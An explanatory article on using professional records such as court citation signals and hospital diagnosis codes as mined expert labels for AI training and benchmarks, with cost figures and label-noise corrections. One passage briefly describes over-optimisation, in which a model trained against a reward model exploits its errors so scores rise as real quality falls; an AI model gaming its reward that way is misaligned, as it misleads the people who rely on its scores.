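# Using existing professional records as expert labels for training and evaluating AI

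## Expert labels, their cost, and the records professions keep

An expert label is a qualified person's judgment on one item, made to train or test an AI model. Such labels are expensive, and few people can give them. But judges, doctors, programmers, scientists and editors also record judgments in their normal work, often in fixed formats that a program can find and read. Developers can use those records in place of some of the labels they would otherwise buy.

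A Connecticut court opinion, *State v. Lenarz*, contains a small example. The court wrote that when the government has intruded on privileged messages between a defendant and his lawyer, and the messages do not contain his trial strategy, the defendant must show that the intrusion harmed him. It cited supporting cases, then added "but see *State v. Cory*", noting in parentheses that under *Cory* a defendant need not show harm. "But see" is one of a short list of citation signals defined in the *Bluebook*, the standard American manual of legal citation, and it means that the cited case goes against the point just made. The judge used the signal to tell the parties and later courts that *Cory* weakens the argument, and so labeled the precedent without intending to.

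Gupta, Rice and O'Connor (2025), in *𝛿-Stance*, turned millions of such citations into training data. Gupta (2026), in *Research Statement*, gives the practical reason that large language models are costly to run at that scale and training smaller ones takes a great deal of annotation by hand. The citations follow a professional convention, which is a rule-governed way for members of a profession to record a judgment as part of their normal work. A mined label is one that a program extracts from such a record. The extraction rule is the procedure that finds the record and maps it to a value, here "but see" to "weakens".

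### What a label is for

In supervised training, the model predicts each item's label, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the recorded label more probable next time. Labels also serve as the answer key for a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions that developers use to compare models. The model is not trained on these labels. Developers can also use labels to train a reward model, which scores the outputs of another model that is still in training.

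Reward models are used in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, receives a score, and learns to produce outputs that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores are based on people's choices of the better of two outputs. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, commonly by assuming that a person prefers output A to output B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), where r is the score the reward model gives. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. Once fitted, the reward model can score any number of outputs that no person has seen.

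Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not need this imitation of human taste. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) describes how a verifier grades each output for correctness, for instance by running unit tests on code or comparing a final answer with the known one. These checks cost little, and where a good verifier exists, developers have much less need of expert labels. Most professional work has no such verifier. No program can test whether a legal memo is sound, so the reward has to come from experts or from a reward model trained on their judgements. The reward model will make some errors, and a model trained against it for long enough tends to exploit them. The score then keeps rising while the real quality of the work falls, which is called over-optimisation.

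### Too much to judge, or too hard to judge

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too time-consuming or too difficult for people to judge directly. Ye and Benton distinguish these two cases. In the first, experts could judge any single output, but the model produces far more than they have time to read. In the second, no human expert could judge the output, even with unlimited time.

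Ye and Benton trained models directly on the scores of an "expert", a stronger AI model standing in for a person, to write short stories in one experiment and research plans in another. The training used on the order of 100,000 scored samples. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to decide which of two legal documents was better. At that pace, 100,000 comparisons would take 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one lawyer, for a single task and a single training run.

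Mining records addresses this shortage of time, since professionals have already made the judgments and somebody else has paid for them. It does not by itself address the shortage of ability, because a judge cannot write "but see" against an argument that no judge can follow. Extending this approach to work beyond human experts requires a further argument, either that a model trained on the records will still judge correctly on work harder than they cover, or that later events reveal mistakes nobody could have seen at the time. Both arguments may be right, but having many labels on ordinary cases does not establish them.

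### What expert labels cost

Hourly rates vary widely, and they depend at least as much on who is recruited as on the subject. For *ORCA* (2026), a benchmark on translating data-science code, nine people spent a total of about 1,400 hours writing and checking translations at $24 an hour, or about $33,600. For *DLawBench* (2026), a test of how models handle a legal consultation, annotators with legal training earned the equivalent of $25 to $40 an hour, and the legal experts who checked the results earned $40 to $60. In the study by Yang and colleagues, 51 practising lawyers made 3,069 judgments in 242 hours. The researchers valued this time at $48,500, or about $16 a judgment, counting lawyers from large firms at $1,000 an hour and the rest at $125. Many of the lawyers worked for free, so the total is an estimate of what their time was worth, not the amount paid. To attract experts, the recruiters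 for *ProfBench* (2025), which covers several professions, often offered more per hour than a full-time job in the same field.

The price of one item depends mostly on how long an expert takes to make it. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians write rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for scoring an AI system's notes on a patient's visit. The clinicians spent 919 hours on 3,108 accepted rubrics, which comes to about $29.50 each at $100 an hour. 141 physicians built 2,500 cases for *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, at a cost of roughly 1.6 million yuan, or 640 yuan a case.

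Expert work in research mathematics costs even more. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soohak*, budgeted $260,000 for mathematicians to write new problems with solutions, and paid between $36 and $3,623 for each one they accepted. A single problem in the hardest group often took a day or more. They also had to ban contributors who submitted AI-written questions, so a high fee doesn't guarantee an expert's own work. Checking somebody else's problem costs less. For *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), four doctoral students wrote 138 reviews at $26 each, a total of $3,588. Reviewing all of the roughly 14,000 problems at that price would have cost about $364,000, which explains why the builders had only a sample reviewed.

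An obvious objection is that models can now do the labelling cheaply. For *SecureReviewer* (2025), a project on finding security faults in code, a model screened 13,611 candidate examples and rewrote 4,089 for about $46. Experts then spent 185 hours checking 351 examples for quality and refining a test set of 262. At *ORCA*'s wage, their time would cost about $4,400, nearly a hundred times what the model cost. The objection was weaker in 2024, when *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues) found that the leading models were about 35% behind expert annotators on average across tasks in finance, biomedicine and law.

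Those models are long out of date. In a more recent comparison by Shah and colleagues, a model wrote rubrics for two cents apiece. The researchers ranked the same clinical notes by the model's rubrics and by the clinicians', and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. On the first four versions of the note-taking system, two clinicians agreed better with each other (0.47 to 0.57) than a clinician did with the model (0.34 to 0.44). On the last three versions, agreement with the model (0.42 to 0.46) was at least as good as agreement between clinicians (0.38 to 0.43). Part of the change came from the clinicians, who agreed less once nearly all the notes were good and therefore harder to rank. Canvas Medical, which makes the note-taking system, paid for the study. Even if the result is right, the researchers could tell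 that the cheap rubrics were adequate only by comparing them with the expensive ones. Developers who use models for most of their labelling still need some judgments that did not come from a model.

Expensive expert judgments aren't necessarily correct either. In the study by Yang and colleagues, a lawyer comparing two levels of quality agreed with the majority of the other lawyers in only 66.2% of cases, although they were generally reading different versions of the documents. Labels mined from existing records should therefore be compared with the judgments of experts who disagree this much, rather than with those of an expert who never errs.

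Existing records supply the scarcest part of the work, the expert's answer, for free. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in hospital record systems, uses cases in which a specialist had already answered a doctor's written question, so its builders did not have to hire specialists to write answers. Eleven clinicians, most of them in general internal medicine, only had to check that the test questions stayed faithful to what the specialist wrote. Stern, Vishvaksenan and colleagues (2023), in *One Law, Many Languages*, went further and took labels from Swiss court rulings mostly by automatic text matching. They say, without giving a calculation, that data of this quality and volume "would cost billions of dollars to annotate privately". One billion dollars spread over their 638,000 rulings is about $1,570 each. That is a reasonable price for the days judges and clerks spent working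 out the answer, which is probably the fairer thing to count, but far too much for reading a ruling and noting who won.

*How Low Can You Go?* (2025), a paper on doing software engineering research with little data, puts "free" in quotation marks when describing labels from historical logs, because they often contain errors.

### What makes a record minable

Whether a record can stand in for an expert label depends on four things. The first is a prescribed meaning, so that whoever writes the extraction rule does not have to guess what the record's author intended. That meaning also limits what the label can be used for. The outcome of a lawsuit shows clearly who won, but Yang and colleagues warn against treating it as a sign of which side had the better brief, because strong briefs fail on bad facts and weak ones succeed when the law is plainly on their side.

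The author must also be qualified in the matter at hand, or the label is not an expert's. The author should face some consequence for getting it wrong, since people take more care when they do. And the record needs to be machine-readable, or it won't be possible to collect labels in volume or save money. Machine readability is a matter of degree. For Switzerland's highest court, Stern and colleagues could take citations directly from tags in its web pages, but for the cantonal courts they had to write text patterns. To extract who won, they first had to isolate the final section of each ruling, because the same words appear elsewhere with other meanings.

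A diagnosis code meets all four criteria. Hospitals assign these codes to a patient's stay from a standard classification of diseases. Official guidelines define when each code applies, and trained coders choose it based on what the doctors wrote. In the United States, an insurer may refuse payment over a wrong code, and a deliberately false one on a government claim can amount to fraud. The code is stored as a short string in a database. However, when one code brings a higher payment than another, the hospital has a reason to favour it even if it is less accurate.

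A forum upvote is the easiest of these records to read by machine, but it meets none of the other criteria. It has no fixed meaning, since one reader may upvote a post because he agrees with it and another because it is funny. Anyone with an account can vote, and voting badly has no consequences. Some forums have tighter rules. On ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit where people invite others to change their opinions, the person who posted the opinion awards a "delta" to a comment that changed his mind. *A Benchmark for Cross-Domain Argumentative Stance Classification on Social Media* (2024) uses comments with a delta as examples of counterarguments. The delta is a convention with a prescribed meaning, though not a professional one, and the poster is the best authority on whether his own mind changed. But he need not know anything about the subject, so the award is no evidence that the argument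 was correct.

Unit tests are harder to classify. A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on an input and compares the result with the one the programmer expected. Its meaning is exact, the programmer is usually qualified, and a failed test often holds up a release. But the programmer made only one judgment, about what the code should do. If ten thousand attempted solutions later pass or fail the test, nobody has judged any of them. Those results come from a verifier, so they belong with verifiable rewards. The professional convention in software is code review, in which a project's maintainers read a proposed change and decide whether to accept it.

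The *Bluebook* signal does well on meaning, authorship and form. The manual defines each phrase, the definitions have been largely stable since the 1980s, and a judge answers for the opinion even if a clerk drafted it. The signal is weaker on consequence. If a court cites an opposing case as support, the losing side has good reason to notice, and a higher court may correct the error. The choice between "see", which marks clear support, and "cf.", which marks support by analogy, matters much less because it will rarely change who wins. The signals are therefore probably more reliable about whether a precedent helps or hurts than about how much.

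## How a record becomes a label and how its error is measured

Brazil's Superior Tribunal de Justiça, the country's highest court for most questions of federal law, publishes statements of settled case law to help judges decide recurring questions in the same way. Under each statement, the court lists the earlier decisions that support it. *Datasets for Portuguese Legal Semantic Textual Similarity* (da Silva Junior, Corval and colleagues, 2023) takes labels from these lists for a different task, predicting how similar two decisions are so that lawyers and judges can search for comparable cases. The project followed all the usual steps and has common weaknesses.

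### From court archive to training set

The researchers downloaded the court's decisions and dropped duplicates and incomplete entries, which left 7,403 decisions under 1,458 statements of settled law. They then paired decisions and scored each pair's similarity by where the court had filed them. A pair under the same statement scored 4.5, a pair that shared only a broader category scored 3, and a pair from different fields of law scored 0.5. The researchers added some random variation to each score to imitate the way human annotators differ, though this variation carries no information about the pair. They then balanced the classes, combining the groups in similar proportions so that a model could not do well by always guessing the most common answer. This produced 51,437 scored pairs, with 36,010 for training and the rest for tuning and testing.

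Most of the guesswork is in mapping the record to a label value. The court's list shows that two decisions support the same legal proposition, but not whether they are alike in other respects. The researchers chose the values 4.5, 3 and 0.5 themselves.

Measuring how well a rule works requires a gold set, a small sample that experts label from scratch. Here 27 master's students in law scored 140 pairs on a five-point scale. Of the 100 pairs scored by two students each, only 32 received the same score from both. On 22 pairs, one student found the decisions unrelated or nearly unrelated, and the other found them similar. In one of these pairs, the decisions dealt with the same formal requirements for an appeal but entirely different disputes. A third expert sided with the student who had ignored the formal requirements, because every appeal has to meet them.

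On the 32 pairs where the students agreed, their scores had a correlation of 0.45 with the mined scores. da Silva Junior and colleagues call this moderate and the labels useful. But with so few pairs, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.69, so the labels could be nearly worthless or fairly good. Leaving out the disputed pairs probably also made the rule look more accurate than it is, because those pairs were harder to score.

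Besides removing duplicates, filtering can check extracted values against rules. For *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) mined published papers for measurements of crystals that bend light differently under a voltage. These are measurements rather than judgments, but the extraction problem is the same. Their program checked 816 candidate values against rules about sources and about what a crystal's symmetry allows, then accepted 414, held 215 for review and rejected 187. The team compared the program's output with 303 values that people had read by hand from 16 papers. Only 51% of the program's values were right in every field, and it had found only 48% of the hand-read values. In an earlier run, nearly half of the wrong entries were correct numbers attached to the wrong quantity or condition.

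When a program finds more values, a smaller share of them is usually correct. When Manoj and colleagues let the program read images of the pages too, the share of values it found rose from 37% to 43%, but the share of those that were correct fell from 46% to 38%. They rejected the change.

The last step is to train or test a model on the labels. A test set drawn from the same mined labels has the same kinds of mistakes as the training set, so a model can score well by learning the extraction rule, including its mistakes. Items that experts have labelled are safer for a final test.

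### Counting the errors

Many mined labels have just two values, positive and negative, and two error rates describe them. The false-positive rate α is the share of truly negative items that the record marks positive. The false-negative rate β is the share of truly positive items that it marks negative. If a share π of all items is truly positive, the observed positive rate is

p = π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α

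The positive predictive value is the share of marked positives that are actually positive, or π(1 − β)/p. Studies of hospital codes, such as those for heart attacks, report it more often than any other measure because it only requires checking the patients who have the code.

The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the positives are. If 100 of 1,000 items are truly positive and both error rates are 10%, the record marks as positive 90 of the 100 positives and 90 of the 900 negatives. The observed positive rate is 18%, and the positive predictive value is 50%. If half of the items were truly positive, the same error rates would give a positive predictive value of 90%.

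Balancing the classes can therefore raise the share of wrong labels. In the example, 100 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. Suppose the builder keeps all 180 marked positives and randomly samples 180 of the 820 marked negatives. The balanced set keeps all 90 false positives, and the sample includes about two false negatives, so about 92 of the 360 labels are wrong, or 26% instead of 10%. Anyone who balances a mined dataset should measure its errors again afterwards.

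Solving the formula for π recovers the true rate from the observed one:

π = (p − α)/(1 − α − β)

In the example, (0.18 − 0.10)/0.80 gives back 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. Evaluators of language models have revived it because they often have one model mark another's answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it, with the error rates estimated from a small set of human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to 65,704 pairs of peer-review comments that a model had sorted into similar and dissimilar. On a checked sample, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. With those rates, an observed 10% share of similar pairs becomes about 8.1%. The sample was built around AI-written reviews and contained no pairs of comments by two humans,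 so the error rates might differ for those pairs.

Borrowing error rates in this way can produce badly wrong results. The denominator, 1 − α − β, is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels no better than chance, and when it is small, a slight mistake in the error rates causes a large one in the result. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured this denominator for a model judging answers to biology questions and found that it was 0.38 for answers from one system and only 0.09 for answers from another. In one comparison, using error rates borrowed across systems ranked the weaker system higher, with high apparent confidence. Error rates measured at one hospital or in one court may be just as unreliable when applied to another.

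The correction also fails when the record misses every case of what is being measured. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic check on AI agents handling transactions flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Because p is zero, the formula estimates a defect rate of zero or less.

### What wrong labels do to a model's score

Suppose the labels of a test are wrong at random with probability r, whatever the item. A model with true accuracy a then agrees with the label in two situations: when both are right, and when both are wrong, since with two classes there is only one wrong answer. Its measured accuracy is

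m = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

If 15% of the labels are wrong (r = 0.15), a model that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15, or 81.5%, against them. A perfect model scores 85%. The formula a = (m − r)/(1 − 2r) converts the measured score m back to the true accuracy a. In this example, (0.815 − 0.15)/0.70 gives 95%.

The measured difference between two models also shrinks, to 1 − 2r times the true difference. Models with true accuracies of 95% and 90% score 81.5% and 78% on this test, so a five-point lead appears as 3.5 points, and confirming it takes more test items.

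The formula assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the labels. A model trained on the same kind of record may break that assumption by learning to make the record's mistakes. If it reproduces all of them, it scores 100% but is right only 85% of the time. A score clearly above 1 − r is therefore a warning that either the estimate of r is too high or the model has learned a pattern in the label errors.

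### Random and systematic error

Random label errors don't change which model training should find, but they increase the number of labels needed to find it. Training in effect compares candidate models by how well they fit the labels. As Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, random errors preserve the expected order of the candidates, so the best one still ranks first if there is enough data. But an error rate of r multiplies the gaps between their expected scores by 1 − 2r, while the chance variation in each score stays about the same. That variation falls with the square root of the number of labels, so making up for the smaller gaps takes about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many labels.

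| Share of wrong labels, r | Score of a perfect model | Score of a model that is right 95% of the time | Labels needed, compared with clean ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 90.5% | 1.2 times |
| 0.15 | 85% | 81.5% | 2 times |
| 0.30 | 70% | 68% | 6.3 times |
| 0.40 | 60% | 59% | 25 times |

This favors mined labels, which cost little. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) uses the same reasoning to derive a rule for buying data. For random errors, the rule is roughly to multiply the price of a label by 1/(1 − 2r)², where r is the error rate. A ten-cent label that is wrong 30% of the time is therefore equivalent to an error-free label priced at about 63 cents, still far below the $16 or so at which Yang and colleagues valued a lawyer's judgment.

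The result applies only to a learner that finds the candidate with the fewest disagreements with the labels, whereas real training minimises a smoother penalty. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) cites earlier proofs that simple linear models can do little better than guessing even when few labels are wrong and the errors are random. Large neural networks are less affected by such errors.

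Systematic error depends on the content of the item, so a model can learn it. If a hospital always picks the better-paid of two codes for borderline patients, a model trained on ten times as many records will only learn that preference more firmly. More records don't remove the bias from an estimate either. If the true rate of a diagnosis is 30% and the coding habit adds five points, the chance error falls from about 1.4 points with 1,000 records to about 0.14 with 100,000, but the estimate is still five points too high. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites experiments in which robust models tolerated errors spread evenly over the classes, while errors that favoured particular classes reduced accuracy by up to about 20% when 20% of the labels were wrong.

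Some systematic errors are less harmful. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that consistently shifting the ratings used to train reward models barely changed their performance on clean data, whereas random errors lowered it steadily. A consistent shift leaves the order of the outputs nearly intact, and a reward model mostly needs that order. So a uniformly harsh reviewer may do little harm, but one who is harsh only towards unfamiliar methods changes which paper ranks higher.

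Professional records probably contain more systematic error than random error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes even ordinary annotation mistakes as structured and predictable, and professionals also have habits, house rules and financial interests that can skew their records in consistent ways. An overall error rate combines both kinds of error. Comparing error rates between courts, hospitals or types of case within the gold set can separate them, but this takes a larger gold set than most projects have.

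### Correcting for the errors

The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and one family of methods changes it to allow for wrong labels. If the label on an item is y and labels are wrong at random with probability r, the corrected loss is

[(1 − r) × loss(y) − r × loss(other label)]/(1 − 2r)

This equals the loss on the true label when averaged over the chance that y is wrong, because the unwanted terms cancel. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) credits the method to Natarajan and colleagues (2013) and gives the version for unequal false-positive and false-negative rates. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* applied it to neural networks, estimating the error rates before the main training. The basic correction uses one error rate per class, so it removes only part of the problem if borderline cases are mislabeled more often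 than clear ones, as they surely are in medicine and law.

Another approach, from Dawid and Skene in 1979, combines several imperfect sources without knowing any true answers. It starts with a majority vote on each item and estimates each source's error rates from the result. Then it recomputes the answers, giving more weight to the more accurate sources, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Data programming, introduced in 2016, applies the same idea to short programs instead of people. One program might search a ruling for a phrase and another might search a database for a code, and each assigns a label or abstains.

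The accuracy of three sources can be calculated from how often each pair agrees, provided that their errors are independent, each source is as accurate on positives as on negatives, and all three are better than chance. For a source with accuracy a, let c = 2a − 1, so that c is 1 for perfect accuracy and 0 for chance. Sources 1 and 2 agree with probability (1 + c₁c₂)/2, and the same formula applies to the other pairs. Suppose sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, sources 1 and 3 on 66%, and sources 2 and 3 on 62%. Then c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.32 and c₂c₃ = 0.24. This gives c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8 and source 1 is right 90% of the time.

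The method is still in use. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) presents Weaver, a system that estimates the accuracy of many weak checkers of AI answers in this way and weights them accordingly. The method's main weakness is its assumption that sources make errors independently. A diagnosis code and an insurance claim from the same hospital stay may both come from one coder's decision, and if that decision was wrong, their agreement makes both look accurate.

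Only new expert labels can reveal an error that all the sources share. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses a small gold set to correct an average over many less reliable labels. Suppose 30% of 50,000 mined labels are positive. Experts relabel a random 400 of the items and find 22% positive, while 28% of the mined labels for those same items are positive. The mined rate is six points too high, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 24%. This estimate is right on average whatever pattern the errors follow, as long as the gold set is a random sample of the same items. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight that reduces the influence of the mined labels when they are poor.

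How much expert work this saves depends on the correlation between mined and expert labels. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) showed that when comparing translation systems with plenty of automatic scores, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation. The 51,437 Brazilian labels, with a correlation of 0.45, would therefore save only about 20% of the expert labels needed to estimate an average. If the correlation is very low, using the gold set alone is better. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that for normally distributed data with n gold labels, mined labels help only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.19 for 30 gold labels and 0.10 for 100.

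The correction applies to averages, such as an error rate or a model's overall score. It does not change the other 49,600 labels, so a model trained on them still learns their mistakes.

### Cases without a label

Sometimes a label exists only for cases in which a professional made a certain decision. Researchers call these selective labels, and they violate the assumption so far that an expert could supply the right answer for any item. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses the standard example, bail. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and a model is supposed to predict whether he would return to court if released. If the judge keeps him in jail, nobody can observe whether he would have returned.

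Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge detains 40 who worried him in the courtroom and releases 60, of whom six fail to appear. A model trained on the released defendants estimates a 10% risk of failing to appear. If 16 of the 40 detained defendants would have failed to appear, the true risk for the whole group is 22%, and a court that followed the model would release too many people. More cases from the same judge would not correct this error. Lenders have the same problem because they see repayment only on loans they made. Journals have it too, because a paper without a correction may be sound or may have had no careful readers.

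The usual remedy for an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to the labelled cases that resemble the missing ones. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that this often fails even when the file contains everything the decision-maker knew. If judges detain every defendant of a certain kind, there are no released defendants of that kind to weight. They suggest using the experts' decision as the label where experts consistently agree. This supplies the missing labels, but the model also learns any mistake the experts share.

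*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses disagreement between judges instead. If cases are assigned more or less by chance, a lenient judge's records supply some of the labels missing from a strict judge's. In the example, the strict judge's records show only that between 6 and 46 of the 100 would fail to appear. If a lenient judge releases 90 of a similar 100 and 18 of them fail to appear, the range narrows to between 18 and 28. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives similar ranges for an algorithm's performance when the judge knows more than the file contains. Without further assumptions, the records may support only a range rather than a single number.

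### Many poor labels or a few good ones

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how much of it to spend on experts. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice using standard language tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. The good labels were the tasks' own answers, and the poor ones came from a small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, first trained on 8,000 correct examples. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on poor labels and then on good ones, and varied how they split the budget between the two.

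The prices were notional. In the main experiment, a good label cost $1 and a poor one 10 cents, with 50 cents and one cent as alternatives, and budgets ran from $16 to $8,192. It was best to buy only poor labels with budgets up to $64, a mixture at $256 and $512, and only good labels from $1,024. Poor labels improve the model at first, but once it has learned most of what it can from them, a dollar spent on good labels improves it more. These thresholds scale with the price of an expert label, so at $16 a judgment, the study's $1,024 budget corresponds to about $16,400.

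Averaged over three of the tasks, accuracy rose from 70% at a budget of $65 to 77% at $257, 82% at $1,025 and 87% at $4,097. At $257 the best mixture had nine poor labels for every good one, so a little over half of the money still went on good labels. Using the good labels for the items where the half-trained model's predictions were least certain raised accuracy at that budget to 79%. Putting two worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy at most of the budgets, by up to five points.

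Larger models needed fewer good labels. On MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, 256 to 1,024 good labels were enough to elicit most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge, but not reliably enough for the 8B model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest its training service accepted, so the researchers found no budget at which poor labels helped it. For current models, which are newer than these, expert labels alone probably become the better purchase at an even smaller budget, at least on tasks for which the model already has the knowledge.

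That condition matters because the tasks resemble material in the models' original training data, so a few labels may have been enough to show them which question to answer. Long pieces of professional work could need many more labels. The three models in the scaling test differed in more than size, which makes the trend hard to interpret. Mallen and Belrose point out that they tested only two-way classification and could not study accuracy above 99%, where good labels might matter either more or less for settling edge cases.

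The most serious objection for mined labels is that the experiment's poor labels came from a small model, whose mistakes may be quite unlike those of hurried people. Errors caused by a hospital's billing habits are different again. Other researchers had found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than those labels, but is less likely to when the mistakes form a simple pattern it can copy. Repeating the experiment with real records as the poor labels and new expert judgments as the good ones would show how far its result holds for a given profession.

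## Citation signals in court opinions

Georgetown Law's *Bluebook Signals Explained* (2026) divides citation signals into four categories: support, comparison, contradiction and background. These signals label the author's attitude toward the cited source, whereas a program reading a scientific paper has to work it out from the surrounding text because scientific citations have no signals.

### What each signal means

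According to the Tarlton Law Library at the University of Texas, signals in the same family differ in how much reasoning they leave to the reader. A citation with no signal means the case states the point outright. "See" means the case clearly supports the point, but the reader has to draw an inference. "Accord" adds a case that agrees with one just quoted or discussed, often from another state. "See also" adds somewhat weaker support, and "cf." introduces a case about something different that supports the point by analogy. For opposing cases, the State Bar of Arizona defines "contra" as an explicit contradiction, "but see" as an indirect one and "but cf." as a contradiction by analogy. "See generally" points to background reading.

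Many citations end with a parenthetical, a short note in brackets on what the case held or why it matters. Older guidance was looser about these notes than Gupta and colleagues, who describe them as compulsory. A table from Jacksonville University lists them as strongly recommended after "cf." and "but cf.", encouraged after "see also", and not needed after "see", "accord", "contra" and "but see". According to Georgetown Law's *Parentheticals* (2026), the recommendation became a requirement for some signals only in the current 22nd edition of the *Bluebook*. The opinions behind 𝛿-Stance end in 2020, before that change, and the extraction rule keeps only citations with a parenthetical. Whether a citation became a label therefore depended partly on whether the judge chose to explain it.

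### One passage, three labels

In *State v. Lenarz*, the court required a defendant to prove harm if the messages the government read did not contain his trial strategy. It cited supporting cases before the "but see" for *Cory*. "See" introduces *United States v. Steele*, in which the defendants lost because they had not shown that the government obtained their strategy or tainted evidence. "Cf." introduces *United States v. Morrison*, in which the defendant could get no relief without proof of harm. *Morrison* supports the rule only by analogy because it concerns the remedy, not the violation.

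The program takes the text before the first signal as the argument, the note in brackets as a summary of the case, and the signal as the label. Each citation becomes a triple of argument, summary and stance value, here +2 for *Steele*, +1 for *Morrison* and −2 for *Cory*. The sign shows whether the case strengthens or weakens the argument, and the size shows by how much.

The label applies only to the judge's summary of the case. Elsewhere in the opinion, which FindLaw's *State of Connecticut v. Patrick J. Lenarz* reproduces, the court summarises *Morrison* differently, saying that the Supreme Court assumed a violation without deciding the point and refused to dismiss the charges because the violation had done no harm. A judge who writes both the argument and the summary can fit one to the other, so the two match more neatly than anything a lawyer finds when searching unread cases. A tool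 for sorting unread cases would need summaries from another source, a limitation that Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

The passage also deals with a situation that was not before the court. The court reversed Lenarz's conviction because the prosecutor had read notes that did contain the defense strategy. Neither side had much reason to contest these three signals.

### Two million labels, few of them negative

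Harvard's Caselaw Access Project holds about 7 million published American opinions. Gupta and colleagues split them into paragraphs and cut each paragraph at its first signal. They used only cases cited in the first sentence after the signal, to avoid attaching a case to the wrong argument. They dropped bracketed notes of eight words or fewer, which tend to give only a date or a court. They also dropped short arguments. The paper gives the cut-off as 50 words but reports a shortest argument of 20. These steps left 2,269,362 triples.

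| Stance value | Signal | Share of all triples |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | e.g. | 10.8% |
| +2.5 | accord | 1.5% |
| +2 | see | 55.8% |
| +1.5 | see also | 22.7% |
| +1 | cf. | 6.7% |
| 0 | see generally | 1.1% |
| −1 | but cf. | 0.2% |
| −2 | but see | 1.2% |
| −3 | contra | 0.1% |

The researchers chose the stance values. The *Bluebook* definitions suggest their order, but judges didn't decide that "see" is twice as strong as "cf." The table also has no row for citations without a signal, because the program finds citations by looking for signal words. The Alabama Lawyer's *Mixed Signals* ranks a citation without a signal as the strongest, so the dataset probably lacks many of the citations that give the most direct support.

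Only 34,097 triples, or 1.5%, are negative. Gupta and colleagues explain that writers often discuss contrary cases in the text instead of just citing them with a negative signal. A precedent that threatens the result usually takes a paragraph to answer, so the negative triples are selective labels, mostly for contrary cases that the judge thought needed little discussion. A training set built from them may include few of the precedents that matter most to the losing side.

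The shortage also limited the experiments, because the researchers wanted equal numbers of all nine signals and had only 1,772 examples of "contra". The main experiments used 15,948 triples (nine times 1,772), with 14,283 for training, 450 for tuning and 1,215 for testing. This was less than 1% of the dataset.

A classifier that does well on such a balanced test may do badly on real opinions. Suppose it catches 80% of the negative citations and wrongly flags 10% of the supporting ones. If half of the citations are negative, 89% of its flags are correct, but if 1.5% are negative, as in the full dataset, only 11% of its flags are correct.

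### How well models predict the signal

Gupta and colleagues gave models an argument and a case summary and asked which of the nine signals belonged between them. They scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of true examples it finds. Random guessing would score about 0.11. GPT-4o, prompted with the definitions but not trained on any examples, scored 0.20. Mistral-7B, a much smaller open model, scored 0.40 after training on the triples.

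GPT-4o did far better when it only had to tell support from opposition, scoring 0.81 on strengthening cases and 0.77 on weakening ones. The trained models were no better than GPT-4o at recognising strengthening cases. Their advantage came from judging how strong the support was, and some of that may have come from the wording of the arguments. The largest gain was on "e.g.", where the argument often contains a phrase such as "a number of courts have concluded". A model can learn that this phrase goes with "e.g." without weighing how well the case supports the point.

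A smaller test used only "see", "accord", "cf." and "contra". GPT-4o scored 0.49 and the trained Mistral 0.58. The researchers also tested LegalBERT, a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words. It had trained on the same collection of opinions, which contgained huge numbers of signals in their usual context, but it scored only 0.19 at filling in a hidden signal, below the 0.25 of random guessing. The test's format may explain part of this failure, since it put the gap directly between argument and summary and left out the case name that normally follows a signal. Even so, training on running text that contained the signals was no substitute for training on them as labels.

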